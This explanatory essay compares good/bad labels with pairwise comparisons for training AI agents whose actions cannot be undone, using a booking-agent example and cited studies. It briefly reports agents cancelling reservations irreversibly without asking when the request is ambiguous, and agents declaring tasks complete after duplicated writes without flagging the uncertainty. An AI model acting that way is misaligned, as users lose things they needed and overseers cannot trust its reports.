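# Good/Bad Labels and Pairwise Comparisons as Feedback for Agents Whose Actions Cannot Be Undone

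## Two kinds of feedback, and what an irreversible action leaves to judge

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act on the world, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records in somebody else's database. Developers shape what agents do partly through feedback. A person or another AI model says whether one thing the agent did was good or bad, or which of two things was better. Both kinds of feedback are easy to collect for a chatbot, because the model can always write a second answer. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a file can't undo that and try something else, so whoever judges it sees only one course of events and has nothing to compare it with.

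The agent receives an observation, takes an action, and receives the next observation. The whole sequence from one attempt at a task is a *trajectory*. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its next action, and for agents built on language models the policy is the trained model itself. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) defines a policy as a function from the history so far to a probability distribution over actions. Because actions are chosen with some probability, the same agent with the same request may act in one run and stop to ask in the next.

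The *labeller* is whoever gives the feedback, and an *AI judge* is a language model in that role. With an *absolute label*, the labeller judges one action or trajectory by itself, usually as good or bad, as in "Cancelling that reservation was bad." With a *pairwise comparison*, the labeller judges which of two is better, as in "Asking the user would have been better than cancelling." A *rating* is an absolute judgement on a longer scale, such as 1 to 5. Most experiments comparing absolute and pairwise feedback used ratings, so applying their results to good/bad labels requires some care.

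Labellers are slow and training needs many judgements, so developers often use the collected feedback to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict how good an action or output is. They then train the policy to score well on these predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train simulated robots and game-playing agents, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments.

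### Why comparisons became the usual format

In that experiment, contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one. They could also call a tie or decline to compare. Each query took them three to five seconds on average. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because they had found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores".

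This was an observation from running the project. The project's controlled test of the question used no human scores; a program supplied the true total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons did much better than one trained on these scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The test compared pairwise comparisons only with numerical scores. Nobody in the experiment gave a plain "good" or "bad" label, which requires less of a labeller than a number does.

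Language models made comparisons even easier to collect. Generating a second answer to the same prompt takes a little computing, the labeller can read both answers, and the rejected one changes nothing in the world. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes comparing outputs as the standard pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of training AI assistants.

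Another advantage of prompts is that both answers start from the same place. The robot clips generally didn't, because Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset the simulator to any state they liked. One clip in a pair might look better only because the robot had an easier start, though their method coped with this. The developer of a booking agent could likewise compare Monday's cancellation for one customer with Tuesday's for another, but a labeller would learn little from this about whether Monday's agent should have asked first. To judge that, the labeller needs the *counterfactual alternative*, which is what would have happened from the same situation had the agent acted otherwise.

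### The booking agent

Suppose a user tells a booking agent to cancel a trip, and the agent finds two matching reservations, A and B. Both are non-refundable, and both flights are now full. The agent can cancel A, cancel B, or ask the user which one to cancel. Once it cancels A, nobody will see what would have happened if it had cancelled B or asked.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested almost this case in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. They gave agents 16 requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", each with two matching records and one irreversible tool. When the search listed both records, 6 of 36 older agents went ahead in more than half of their runs. When it showed one record but gave a total of two, 23 of them did. The newest models tested (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra) never went ahead in either case. But when the search returned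 only the first match, with no sign of a second, these three models acted in 93 to 100% of runs.

That last result is a problem for anyone giving feedback, because a labeller who knows about reservation B may mark the cancellation "bad" even though the agent could not have known about it and the search tool was at fault. Training on such labels would probably make the agent hesitate everywhere. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar with instructions. With a search tool that hid any second record, a cautionary line in the prompt made the agent act less often, by about the same amount whether one or two records matched.

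### What counts as irreversible

According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), an error that would be "a correctable misstatement in a chatbot" can become a lasting change once the model has tools. An early irreversible step also limits which corrections are possible later, so its harm includes everything that follows from it. But "irreversible" covers a range of cases. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them if the user turns out to want something different.

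| Class | Effect on the world | Examples | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | None | Reading a file, querying a database | Nothing |
| Reversible | An exact inverse exists | Creating a file, setting a flag | Usually small |
| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket (cancel for a fee), sending an email (send a correction) | Always something, whatever the algorithm |
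| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | A settled payment, deleting unique data without a backup | The agent can no longer fully do what the user wants |

The name "idempotent" is a little misleading for the no-effect class. An action is usually called idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of deleting a file. Zhai and colleagues need the stronger condition that the action changes nothing.

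For the booking agent, searching and asking both belong in that class. Cancelling is compensable if the flight still has seats, because the agent could buy one back at today's fare, but irreversible if the flight is full. The same tool call can therefore fall into different classes depending on the state of the flight and what the user is willing to pay, since a "prohibitive" cost for one traveller is a nuisance for another. An action is therefore irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state at a cost the user would accept.

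Researchers draw the line between reversible and irreversible actions in different places, most clearly for email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, put deliberately sending content to outsiders in the highest of their five classes, even when the sender can delete the message, because deleting it doesn't make the reader forget. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) instead uses a scale from 0 for reading to 1 for permanent deletion, with an external message at 0.80 and a committed payment at 0.90.

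Waghmare and Sufi also give a useful test for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or system responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The cancelled reservation meets the first condition, since the confirmation email survives, but fails the other two because the airline would have to reissue the ticket and another passenger may already have the seat. Even a restoration that looks perfect can do damage. In one of their database experiments, dropping the table the agent had created left the database looking exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also erased a row that someone had added later.

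An action can also be irreversible even when the data it changed can be restored. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a task in which an agent must get a board's approval before it changes a system. If the agent skips the approval, resetting the field afterwards restores the record, but the change was still made without authorisation. A labeller who looked only at the final state would find nothing wrong.

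Assigning an action to a class takes judgement, and people differ on it. For *Can You Undo It?*, one of the paper's two authors reviewed a sample of tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft registry and 67 were higher. Any scheme that uses an action's class to determine whether it needs approval is subject to the same disagreement.

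Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best measured estimate of how often deployed agents take irreversible actions. The company had its model Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) from its public API, which other firms use to build on its models. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure covers one provider from late 2025 to early 2026, and the classifier couldn't distinguish real use from tests. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where long runs of file edits add many calls to the total.

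Even if few calls are irreversible, a large share of tasks may include one. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. Irreversible calls surely cluster in certain jobs, so the true share of tasks is probably lower, but Anthropic could not measure it because it could not link API calls into sessions.

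The share of agent actions that cannot be undone may also have grown. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) estimates from downloads that tools which directly modify something outside the model rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though most of those changes are things like file edits, which are often easy to undo. The registry of Waghmare and Sufi puts 115 of 536 tools, or 21.5%, in its highest class. Those labels are drafts, and the figure counts the tools available to agents but does not measure how often agents call them.

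### What is left to judge afterwards

Return to the agent that has cancelled reservation A. What a labeller can say about it depends on what else exists besides the cancellation.

When an agent takes an irreversible action, there is often no second action to compare it with, because the policy produced only one and carried it out. A labeller can still call that action, such as a cancellation, good or bad. For a pairwise comparison, somebody would first have to construct an alternative, for instance by writing down a better action after the fact.

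Some agents propose several actions before they commit to one. The log of such an agent might contain all three options, with "cancel A" marked as the one it carried out. The labeller can then compare alternatives the agent actually proposed in the same situation, or give each one its own good/bad label. Either way, the labeller is judging proposals, and nobody knows what the user would have answered or what would have followed from cancelling B. If the comparison is made after the cancellation, the labeller knows the result of cancelling A but has to guess the results of the other two options.

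A developer may also be able to run the alternative in a copy of the environment. The agent cancels the booking in one copy of the booking system and asks the question in another, and the labeller compares the two complete trajectories and their results, or labels each by itself. Zhao and colleagues worked this way, which let them run each agent 80 times per condition with a tool that was irreversible only inside the test. This method allows the fullest feedback, but only about the copy. A simulated user may answer a clarifying question more readily than a real one, and a mistaken cancellation doesn't cause a real traveller to miss an event such as a wedding.

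These situations are easy to confuse because each can end up as the same row in a dataset, with "ask" preferred to "cancel A". The row doesn't record whether the labeller saw two results, one, or none.

The timing of the judgement also matters. If A and B are equally likely to be the trip the user wanted to cancel, an agent that cancels A without asking is right half the time. A labeller who judges the decision before seeing the result will probably call it bad every time, because of the risk. One who waits for the result may call it good in half the runs.

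Liang and colleagues measured how much ratings given before an outcome is known can differ from ratings given afterwards. They were concerned that the earlier judgement rests on the labeller's own forecast, which the AI's output can influence. People shopped with the help of a chatbot and rated it from 1 to 5, once straight after deciding and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback scored 3.74 at first and 2.65 in hindsight. One trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome scored 3.69 and 3.71. These are ratings of shopping advice, and buyers could return the product, so the size of the gap may not carry over to good/bad labels on a cancelled flight. The same influence on forecasts is plausible there, since a booking agent that announces "Done, your trip is cancelled" also shapes what the user expects.

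Waiting helps only if the labeller finds out what happened. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) examined 1,279 runs in which an agent had carried out the same write at least twice, for example by resending an email after an unclear error. In 90% of them the agent ended by reporting the task complete, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain. A labeller relying on those reports would know no more about the result after the action than before it.

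Judging an action in hindsight takes one outcome for a good/bad label but two for a comparison. An irreversible action in the real world produces only one, so somebody has to simulate or imagine the second. Liang and colleagues were able to train their chatbot on comparisons because a language model simulated an outcome for each side of the pair.

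## What each label tells a learner

A *learner* is whatever a developer trains on the feedback, usually a reward model or the policy itself. Suppose the labeller has a fixed standard and makes only random mistakes. Real labellers are less consistent, but even in this simple case, comparisons leave out information an agent needs, however many the developer collects.

### Two probability models

Let u be the value of an action to the user. The labeller calls an action good if it seems to be worth more than some threshold τ, but perceives the value imperfectly, so close to the threshold the answer could go either way. A standard way to write this is

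P(good) = σ(u − τ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. An action exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance of the label "good". Two units above the threshold the chance is 88%, four units above it is 98%, and four units below it is 2%.

In a comparison, the value of the other action takes the place of the threshold:

P(A over B) = σ(u_A − u_B)

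The statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published the *Bradley–Terry model* in 1952. Developers usually use it to train a reward model on comparisons, adjusting the reward model's scores until the labellers' choices are as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.

These formulas measure value relative to the labeller's noise. Each extra unit of value between A and B multiplies the odds of preferring the better action by e, or about 2.7. If the labeller is more erratic, the same two actions will come out closer together in value.

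Adding an amount h(x) to the value of every action available in a situation x doesn't change the probability of any comparison result in that situation, because the additions cancel in σ((u_A + h(x)) − (u_B + h(x))). This holds for any value of h(x), and h can differ between situations. The same addition does affect the labels, because raising u while τ stays fixed makes "good" more likely.

As a result, a reward model's "zero level is arbitrary for each prompt" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The same is true of public leaderboards such as LMArena, where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous AI models. The votes determine only the differences between the models' scores, so one model's score can be set to any number without changing how well the scores fit the votes. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the site sets Mixtral 8x7B at 1114 and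 places all the other models relative to it.

Comparing actions from different situations removes some of the freedom in h. If labellers compared Monday's cancellation with Tuesday's often enough, h would have to be the same on both days. But comparisons between actions still couldn't determine the one constant shared by all situations.

### When both options are bad

For now, we assume that the booking agent from the earlier example has only two options, cancelling reservation A and cancelling reservation B. We set the *zero point*, the value that separates actions worth taking from actions that should not be taken, at 0, and assume that the labeller's threshold is also 0.

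One user still needs both trips, because she meant a third reservation that the search missed. For her, cancelling A is worth −10 and cancelling B is worth −6. Another user has given up on both trips and wants them cancelled before the airline charges him a no-show fee. For him, the values are 2 and 6.

| | User who needs both trips | User who needs neither |
|---|---|---|
| Value of cancelling A | −10 | 2 |
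| Value of cancelling B | −6 | 6 |
| Chance that the labeller prefers B to A | 98% | 98% |
| Chance of "good" for cancelling A | 0.005% | 88% |
| Chance of "good" for cancelling B | 0.2% | 99.8% |

B is ahead by 4 for both users, so a learner that sees only comparisons gets the same data from each, even though the agent should cancel nothing for the user who needs both trips. A few good/bad labels would distinguish the two users.

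Whether this kind of ambiguity matters depends on what the developer wants to do with the result. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalises this. If two reward functions would produce the same feedback, no amount of that feedback can separate them, but this is harmless as long as the developer would do the same thing under both. Comparisons between A and B are enough for choosing between the two, because every reward function that fits them ranks B first. But some of those functions put B above 0 and others put it below, so the comparisons aren't enough for deciding whether to cancel anything.

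Skalse and colleagues also show that anything computed from an ambiguous object inherits its ambiguity, so later processing can't remove it. A reward model trained only on comparisons between actions therefore lacks the zero point, and so does any policy trained only on that reward model.

Training on comparisons leaves the sign of a reward model's score arbitrary, so a score below zero is not in itself a reason to block an action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley–Terry score has no meaning as a probability, and that uses such as safety gating need an extra calibration step to turn scores into probabilities. That step requires data other than the comparisons, such as a set of good/bad labels.

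There is some evidence that the quality of the better answer, which a comparison hides, matters even for chatbots. *AIR* (2025) describes an experiment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons. The experimenters sorted pairs of answers by the rating of the better answer while controlling the gap between the two ratings. Pairs whose better answer was rated 8 or more produced models that scored 9.35 points higher across the benchmarks than pairs whose better answer was rated 6 or less. A 9 against a 7 and a 3 against a 1 both become "the first is better" in a comparison, but the higher-rated kind of pair was more useful for training. This is only indirect evidence about agents, because the ratings were of text and the result concerns which pairs are useful to learn from.

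### Theorem 4.2 of the KTO paper

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, prove a version of the shift argument that covers how people value what a model does. KTO is a method for training on good/bad labels. It borrows from prospect theory, the account by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Leaving out a scaling constant, the paper writes the value a person places on output y for input x as

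V(x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − z₀(x))

where r is the reward and z₀ is the reference point. The theorem assumes that value has this logistic form and that z₀ stays where it is when the reward shifts. Under those assumptions, for any reward function r_a there is another one, r_b(x, y) = r_a(x, y) + h(x), which gives the same Bradley–Terry preferences and the same optimal policy but a different distribution of values.

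Adding h(x) to the reward doesn't change preferences, because h(x) cancels when two outputs are compared. The optimal policy maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. It gives each output a probability proportional to its original probability times e^r, again leaving out a constant. Adding h(x) multiplies all of these weights by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. But the reference point z₀ stays fixed, so adding a constant h raises every V if h is positive and lowers every V if h is negative.

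The theorem depends on the assumption that the reference point z₀ stays fixed when the reward rises. If z₀ rose along with the reward, the values would stay the same and the theorem would fail. The theorem shows only that if people have a fixed reference point, comparisons can't reveal where they stand relative to it. It doesn't show that they have one. A fixed reference point seems reasonable for irreversible actions. The user who needs both trips won't feel that losing B was a gain just because losing A would have been worse.

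A developer could object that the zero point doesn't matter, since by the theorem the shift leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

The policy can only choose among the options it has. Suppose the original model is equally likely to take each available option. If the only options are cancelling A and cancelling B, the optimal policy cancels B in 98% of runs for both users. If the agent can also ask the user a question, and asking has a value of 0, the policy asks in 99.7% of runs for the user who needs both trips, but in only 0.2% for the user who needs neither, where it still cancels B in 98%. Adding the same amount to all three values would again change nothing. The behaviour changed because of the value of cancelling relative to asking, and comparisons between A and B contain no information about that.

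### Why the zero point decides whether to act

The arithmetic is simplest when the alternative to acting is to abstain. *TIAR* (2026) examines how to train language models to abstain from questions they would get wrong. In one scheme it discusses, a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0. A model with a chance p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average by answering, so it should answer only if p is above 50%.

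An irreversible mistake usually does more harm than a correct action does good. Suppose a wrong cancellation has a reward of −9, a right one has a reward of +1, and not cancelling has a reward of 0. If p is the probability that cancelling is right, the expected reward for cancelling is 10p − 9, so the agent should cancel only if it is more than 90% sure.

Adding 10 to both of these rewards while leaving abstaining at 0 changes no comparison between cancellations, because a right cancellation still beats a wrong one by the same margin. But right and wrong cancellations now earn 11 and 1, both better than abstaining, so the agent should always cancel something. Comparisons between cancellations are therefore equally consistent with an agent that needs to be 90% sure before cancelling and an agent that always cancels.

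The remedy is to include "ask" or "do nothing" among the options the labeller compares. A good/bad label already works this way, because it is mathematically a comparison between the action and an imaginary alternative worth exactly τ.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) builds a reward model from the choices of a labeller who sees one or more responses and can reject them all. If a response has value u and rejecting has value C(x), which can differ for each prompt x, the model learns R = u − C(x), and the probability that the response is acceptable is σ(R). Rejecting always has R = 0, so adding a constant to the other scores would change the predictions. A positive score therefore means that the response is good enough for that prompt.

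Some large collections of human votes already have an option like this. Voters on LMArena can answer that both responses are bad, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a four-way choice of left, right, both good or both bad. Such votes help only if somebody trains on them. Rho and Lee point out that one earlier dataset recorded when neither response was valid, but its makers dropped those cases when they cleaned the data.

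A learner that has a zero point may still have put it in the wrong place, and searching through many options makes errors more likely. Rho and Lee trained a small language model to continue film reviews positively, using a sentiment classifier with added random noise as the labeller. For each of 1,000 prompts, they generated N responses and picked the one with the highest score. As N rose from 1 to 32, the average true quality of the chosen response went up, but the number of responses that the reward model wrongly scored as acceptable also rose, from 104 to 210. With more candidates, a bad one is more likely to get a high score by luck.

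Requiring a higher score when there were more candidates, and checking after the first 16, cut the wrong acceptances to 63. Average true quality fell slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466. The labeller was simulated and the experiment involved no irreversible actions, but an agent that drafts 32 plans and carries out the best-scoring one faces the same problem. It would presumably need to require a higher score than an agent that drafts one plan.

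Labels also give the learner an incomplete answer here, because they reflect u − τ, which shows whether to act only if the labeller's threshold τ is at the zero point. For the user who needs neither trip, cancelling A is worth 2, but a strict labeller with a threshold of 3 would call it "good" only 27% of the time. A developer who wants to learn from labels whether the agent should act would do better to ask "Should the agent have done this, rather than stop and ask?" than "Was this good?"

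### How many bits one judgement carries

With unlimited data, labels would be better than comparisons in every respect. A learner that knows u_A − τ and u_B − τ can subtract one from the other to get u_A − u_B, but it cannot recover either value from u_A − u_B alone. Data is always limited, so it matters how much information the learner gets from each judgement.

A judgement with two possible answers carries at most one bit of information, and it reaches one bit only if the learner considers both answers equally likely beforehand. If a share p of labels are "bad", the average information per label is at most

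H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A good/bad label carries at most about 0.29 bits on average when 5% of an agent's actions are bad, and about 0.08 bits when 1% are bad. In the 1% case, a thousand labels carry at most 81 bits, and about 66 of those come from the ten or so "bad" labels.

These figures are upper limits, because some of a label's unpredictability comes from noise in the labeller's choices. If a labeller tossed a coin for every label, each label would have one bit of entropy, but the learner would learn nothing from it.

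Comparisons have the same limit, and they also carry little information when the answer is obvious. If the learner already knows that B is ahead by 4, another comparison of A and B carries at most 0.13 bits. This matters for agents because somebody often has to construct the second option. Pairing each real action with a ridiculous alternative would produce many confident comparisons that carry very little information. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes a similar point about text, that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the data may teach a model about formatting and when to refuse, but not about subtle truthfulness.

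Throwing away most of the "good" labels to balance the data, since bad actions are rare, moves the zero point. Rho and Lee warn about this for their "reject all" option, and the same formula applies to good/bad labels. If 1% of actions are bad and the developer discards good ones until the classes are equal, every learned value of u − τ falls by ln 99, or about 4.6. An action that labellers would call good 99% of the time then has a predicted chance of only 50% of being called good.

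Rho and Lee conclude that developers should never rebalance. That seems stricter than necessary if the developer recorded how many labels were discarded, because in this simple model they can add the 4.6 back. Rebalancing doesn't change the differences between actions, so a developer who tested the model only on rankings wouldn't notice that anything was wrong.

### How precisely repeated judgements measure a value

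Bits measure how unpredictable the answers are. Fisher information measures how precisely we can estimate a value from n answers. Under the logistic model, a judgement with probability p of one answer and 1 − p of the other adds p(1 − p) to the total Fisher information, which is about ¼ when p is near 50%. With many judgements, the variance of the best estimate is about 1 divided by that total.

If A and B are about equally good, n comparisons give an estimate of u_A − u_B with variance 4/n. If both actions are also close to the threshold τ, n labels of A give an estimate of u_A − τ with variance 4/n, and n labels of B give an estimate of u_B − τ with the same variance. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the 2n labels give an estimate of u_A − u_B with variance 8/n.

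The labeller looks at 2n actions in either format, and comparisons give half the variance that labels do. The advantage of comparisons is larger if the developer pays per answer, since n labels split between A and B would give a variance of 16/n. But comparisons between A and B cannot be used to estimate u_A − τ, however many are collected.

This calculation gives a comparison and a label the same amount of noise, as in Rho and Lee's model, where every option, including "reject all", gets its own random error. A comparison therefore contains one error for each of the two actions, and a label contains one for the action and one for the threshold.

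If instead the threshold has no error and all the noise comes from how the labeller perceives each action, a comparison has twice the noise variance of a label because it contains two perception errors rather than one.

| What the learner wants to know | n comparisons | 2n labels, n for each action |
|---|---|---|
| u_A − u_B, with equal noise in every judgement | 4/n | 8/n |
| u_A − u_B, with noise only in how the labeller perceives each action | about 8/n | 8/n |
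| u_A − τ | No estimate | 4/n |

With this kind of noise, comparisons no longer have an advantage over labels for the same amount of reading, and labels still provide the zero point. Which row is more realistic depends on why labellers make mistakes. Labellers who are inconsistent about what counts as good will give noisier labels than comparisons, but misreading the agent's log will cause errors in both.

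A reward model pools judgements of similar actions in similar situations, so n is better understood as the number of comparable cases than as the number of times the same cancellation is labelled. Rare irreversible actions may have few comparable cases, and these large-sample formulas will then be too optimistic.

The variances also grow quickly as the chance of a "good" label moves away from 50%. For the user who needs both trips, an estimate from n labels would have a variance of about 400/n for the value of cancelling B and about 22,000/n for the value of cancelling A, since nearly every label would be "bad". The developer would need thousands of labels to learn that cancelling B is the lesser harm, but only a few comparisons. Good/bad labels are therefore very good for showing that two actions are terrible, but poor for ranking them.

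### When comparisons beat numerical scores

A numerical score seems to contain strictly more information than a comparison, because two scores also show which item is higher. Comparisons can be more useful only if people compare two things more accurately than they score each one. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) usually found that people did, and proved a theorem about how much more accurate the comparisons need to be.

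In the theorem, people give n answers about d items, each with a true quality between −B and B. A score is the item's quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. A comparison favors the first item if its quality minus the second's, plus normal noise with standard deviation c, is positive. This is the Thurstone model, which is like Bradley–Terry but uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic function. The theorem assumes that n is large, that B and c are known, and that people either score every item equally often or compare every pair equally often.

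Theorem 1 concerns the *minimax risk*, which is the error of the best possible estimation method in the worst case. For scores, the squared error per item is

d·s²/n

For comparisons, it lies between

0.0008·κ·d·c²/n and (5/κ²)·d·c²/n

where κ = Φ(2B/c)·(1 − Φ(2B/c)) and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In words, the error shrinks at the same rate in both formats as answers accumulate, and grows at the same rate as items are added. Which format is better therefore depends only on the noise and on how widely the qualities are spread. Collecting more data of both kinds doesn't change the winner.

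Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons are better when their noise is "low enough". The formulas guarantee this when 5c²/κ² is less than s². Since κ is never more than ¼, the guarantee requires c to be less than about a ninth of s. Scores are guaranteed to be better only if c is more than about 70 times s. Between those limits, the theorem doesn't determine which is better.

The guarantee is even more demanding than the figure of a ninth suggests, because κ shrinks when c is small relative to B. If nearly every comparison of two items goes the same way, the learner can't tell whether the gap between them is large or enormous. For qualities between −1 and 1, the guarantee can apply only if s is above about 33, and scores that noisy would be close to useless. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, restate the theorem for a wider class of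 models and leave the exact boundary open.

Comparisons can probably beat scores with an accuracy advantage much smaller than a factor of nine. For many items of nearly equal quality, a direct calculation puts the error from comparisons at about (π/4)·d·c²/n, which is smaller than the error from scores whenever c is less than about 1.13 times s. If people compared two items by scoring each in their heads and subtracting, c would be 1.41 times s and scores would have the smaller error, so comparisons need to be somewhat more accurate than mental subtraction.

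The theorem is about numerical scores. A good/bad label carries less information than a score because it records only which side of the threshold the score fell on. With the same noise, matching one score takes about 1.57 labels close to the threshold and many more far from it. Comparisons therefore do better against labels than against scores. They match labels when c is about 1.41 times the noise in a label, which is the tie in the middle row of the table above.

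Both papers also assume that the items' qualities add up to zero. Some such assumption is necessary because comparisons reveal only the differences between qualities, and it does no harm when ranking search results or taglines. For a booking agent, it would mean assuming that the compared actions were worth zero to the user on average, when the developer is collecting feedback partly to find out whether the agent should have taken those actions at all.

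## How consistent labellers are in each format

In theory, comparisons are better than ratings only if people make them with less noise. Researchers in crowdsourcing, machine translation and chatbot evaluation have usually found comparisons less noisy, but often only slightly.

Labellers can be consistent in several ways. A labeller can agree with herself, giving the same answer when she rereads the log of the cancelled reservation a week later. She can agree with other labellers who read the same log. Her answers can also agree between formats. They disagree if she calls cancelling A "bad" and asking the user "good", then picks cancelling A when she sees the two side by side.

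The logistic model from the previous section shows how people can agree with themselves more than with each other. Suppose an action is worth 1, and two labellers have thresholds of 0 and 2. One calls the action good 73% of the time and the other 27% of the time. Each would repeat her own label 61% of the time, but the two would agree with each other only 39% of the time. Thresholds don't affect comparisons, so if the two labellers put the same value on every action, they would agree with each other exactly as often as with themselves.

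Percentage agreement is hard to interpret when one answer is much more common than the other. If two labellers each call 95% of an agent's actions good, but pick the "bad" ones at random, they still agree on 90.5% of actions. Many studies therefore report *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the two random labellers. This correction matters more for good/bad labels on agents than for most ratings, because most of a competent agent's actions are good.

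### Direct comparisons against converted scores

Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They gave each task to 100 people and randomly assigned each person to either give numbers or compare pairs. To make the formats comparable, they turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, counting a tie as half an error.

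| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, converted scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
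| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors in every task, but the size of the advantage varied a lot. For city distances, the converted scores were barely better than chance. Taglines and search results had no correct answer, so their "error" is how often people disagreed with one another, and the gaps were only 2 and 5 points. Judging whether an agent should have cancelled a booking seems closer to these two tasks than to estimating the area of a circle.

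Part of the time saving may come from having fewer questions to answer, since ten photographs shown in five pairs require five choices instead of ten estimates. Assuming each item appeared in only one pair, comparisons were quicker per answer in four of the tasks and slower in the other three.

Direct comparisons can have fewer errors than scores without violating the *data-processing inequality*, a result in information theory. Under this inequality, anything computed from data, such as a comparison computed from two scores, cannot contain more information about the truth than the data did. This applies to the converted scores, which the researchers computed from what people had typed in, but not to the direct comparisons, which weren't computed from scores. Somebody may know that Madrid is further from Moscow than Paris is from Rome without having any idea of either distance in kilometres.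 Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare items by scoring each one in their heads and subtracting.

This experiment concerns fine-grained numbers, and repeating it unchanged with good/bad labels would be unfair. Two good actions get the same label, and the conversion would count that tie as half an error even if both labels were right. A fair test would check whether each action was on the side of the threshold that the labeller said.

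### Translation, where the advantage mostly disappears

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) reports a similar test with a different result. The test used 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences from TED talks. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and 14 others picked the better translation in each pair or stated no preference. A quarter of the pairs appeared twice, in separate sections of the task, to measure how well participants agreed with themselves.

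Raters agreed with each other almost equally in both formats, with an alpha of 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. The researchers had picked pairs that differed in quality but not in length, which should have made comparing easier. They then standardised the ratings by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores. This raised the alpha for ratings to 0.28, above the figure for comparisons.

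Raters who compared translations agreed with themselves more than those who rated them one at a time, with an average alpha of 0.51 against 0.40. With so few raters, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The student raters found comparing only slightly easier, at 5.7 against 4.8 on a scale where 10 was very easy. Those giving ratings struggled to weigh different kinds of error against each other, and those comparing struggled when both translations were similar or similarly bad.

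These figures don't fit the simple model with two thresholds. If people differed only in their thresholds, comparisons would close the gap between agreement with oneself and agreement with others. In this experiment the gap was larger for comparisons (0.51 with oneself, 0.24 with others) than for ratings (0.40 and 0.23). Thresholds surely explain some of the disagreement, since standardising helped, but these students must also have valued different things in a translation. One labeller may care most about the money an agent lost and another about whether it had permission, and changing the format won't make them agree.

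Selecting raters for self-consistency improved agreement more than the choice of format did. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the eight most self-consistent of the 16 raters, agreement on standardised ratings rose to 0.51. Agreement on pairwise comparisons rose to 0.39 when they kept the five most self-consistent of the 14 people who made them.

A reward model trained on standardised ratings also ordered translations more accurately than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the comparisons. Accuracy was measured against a ranking by how many edits each translation needed to match a human one. The difference may be partly because the same material supplied 800 ratings but only 400 comparisons.

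Standardising labellers' answers is harder with good/bad labels than with rating scales. A rating scale shows how a labeller spreads her answers, but a labeller who says "bad" 20% of the time may be strict or may have seen worse actions. The developer can estimate each labeller's threshold only if different labellers judge some of the same actions, or at least a comparable mix. The gain from 0.23 to 0.28 was found with rating scales, and good/bad labels will match it only if the developer plans which actions each labeller judges.

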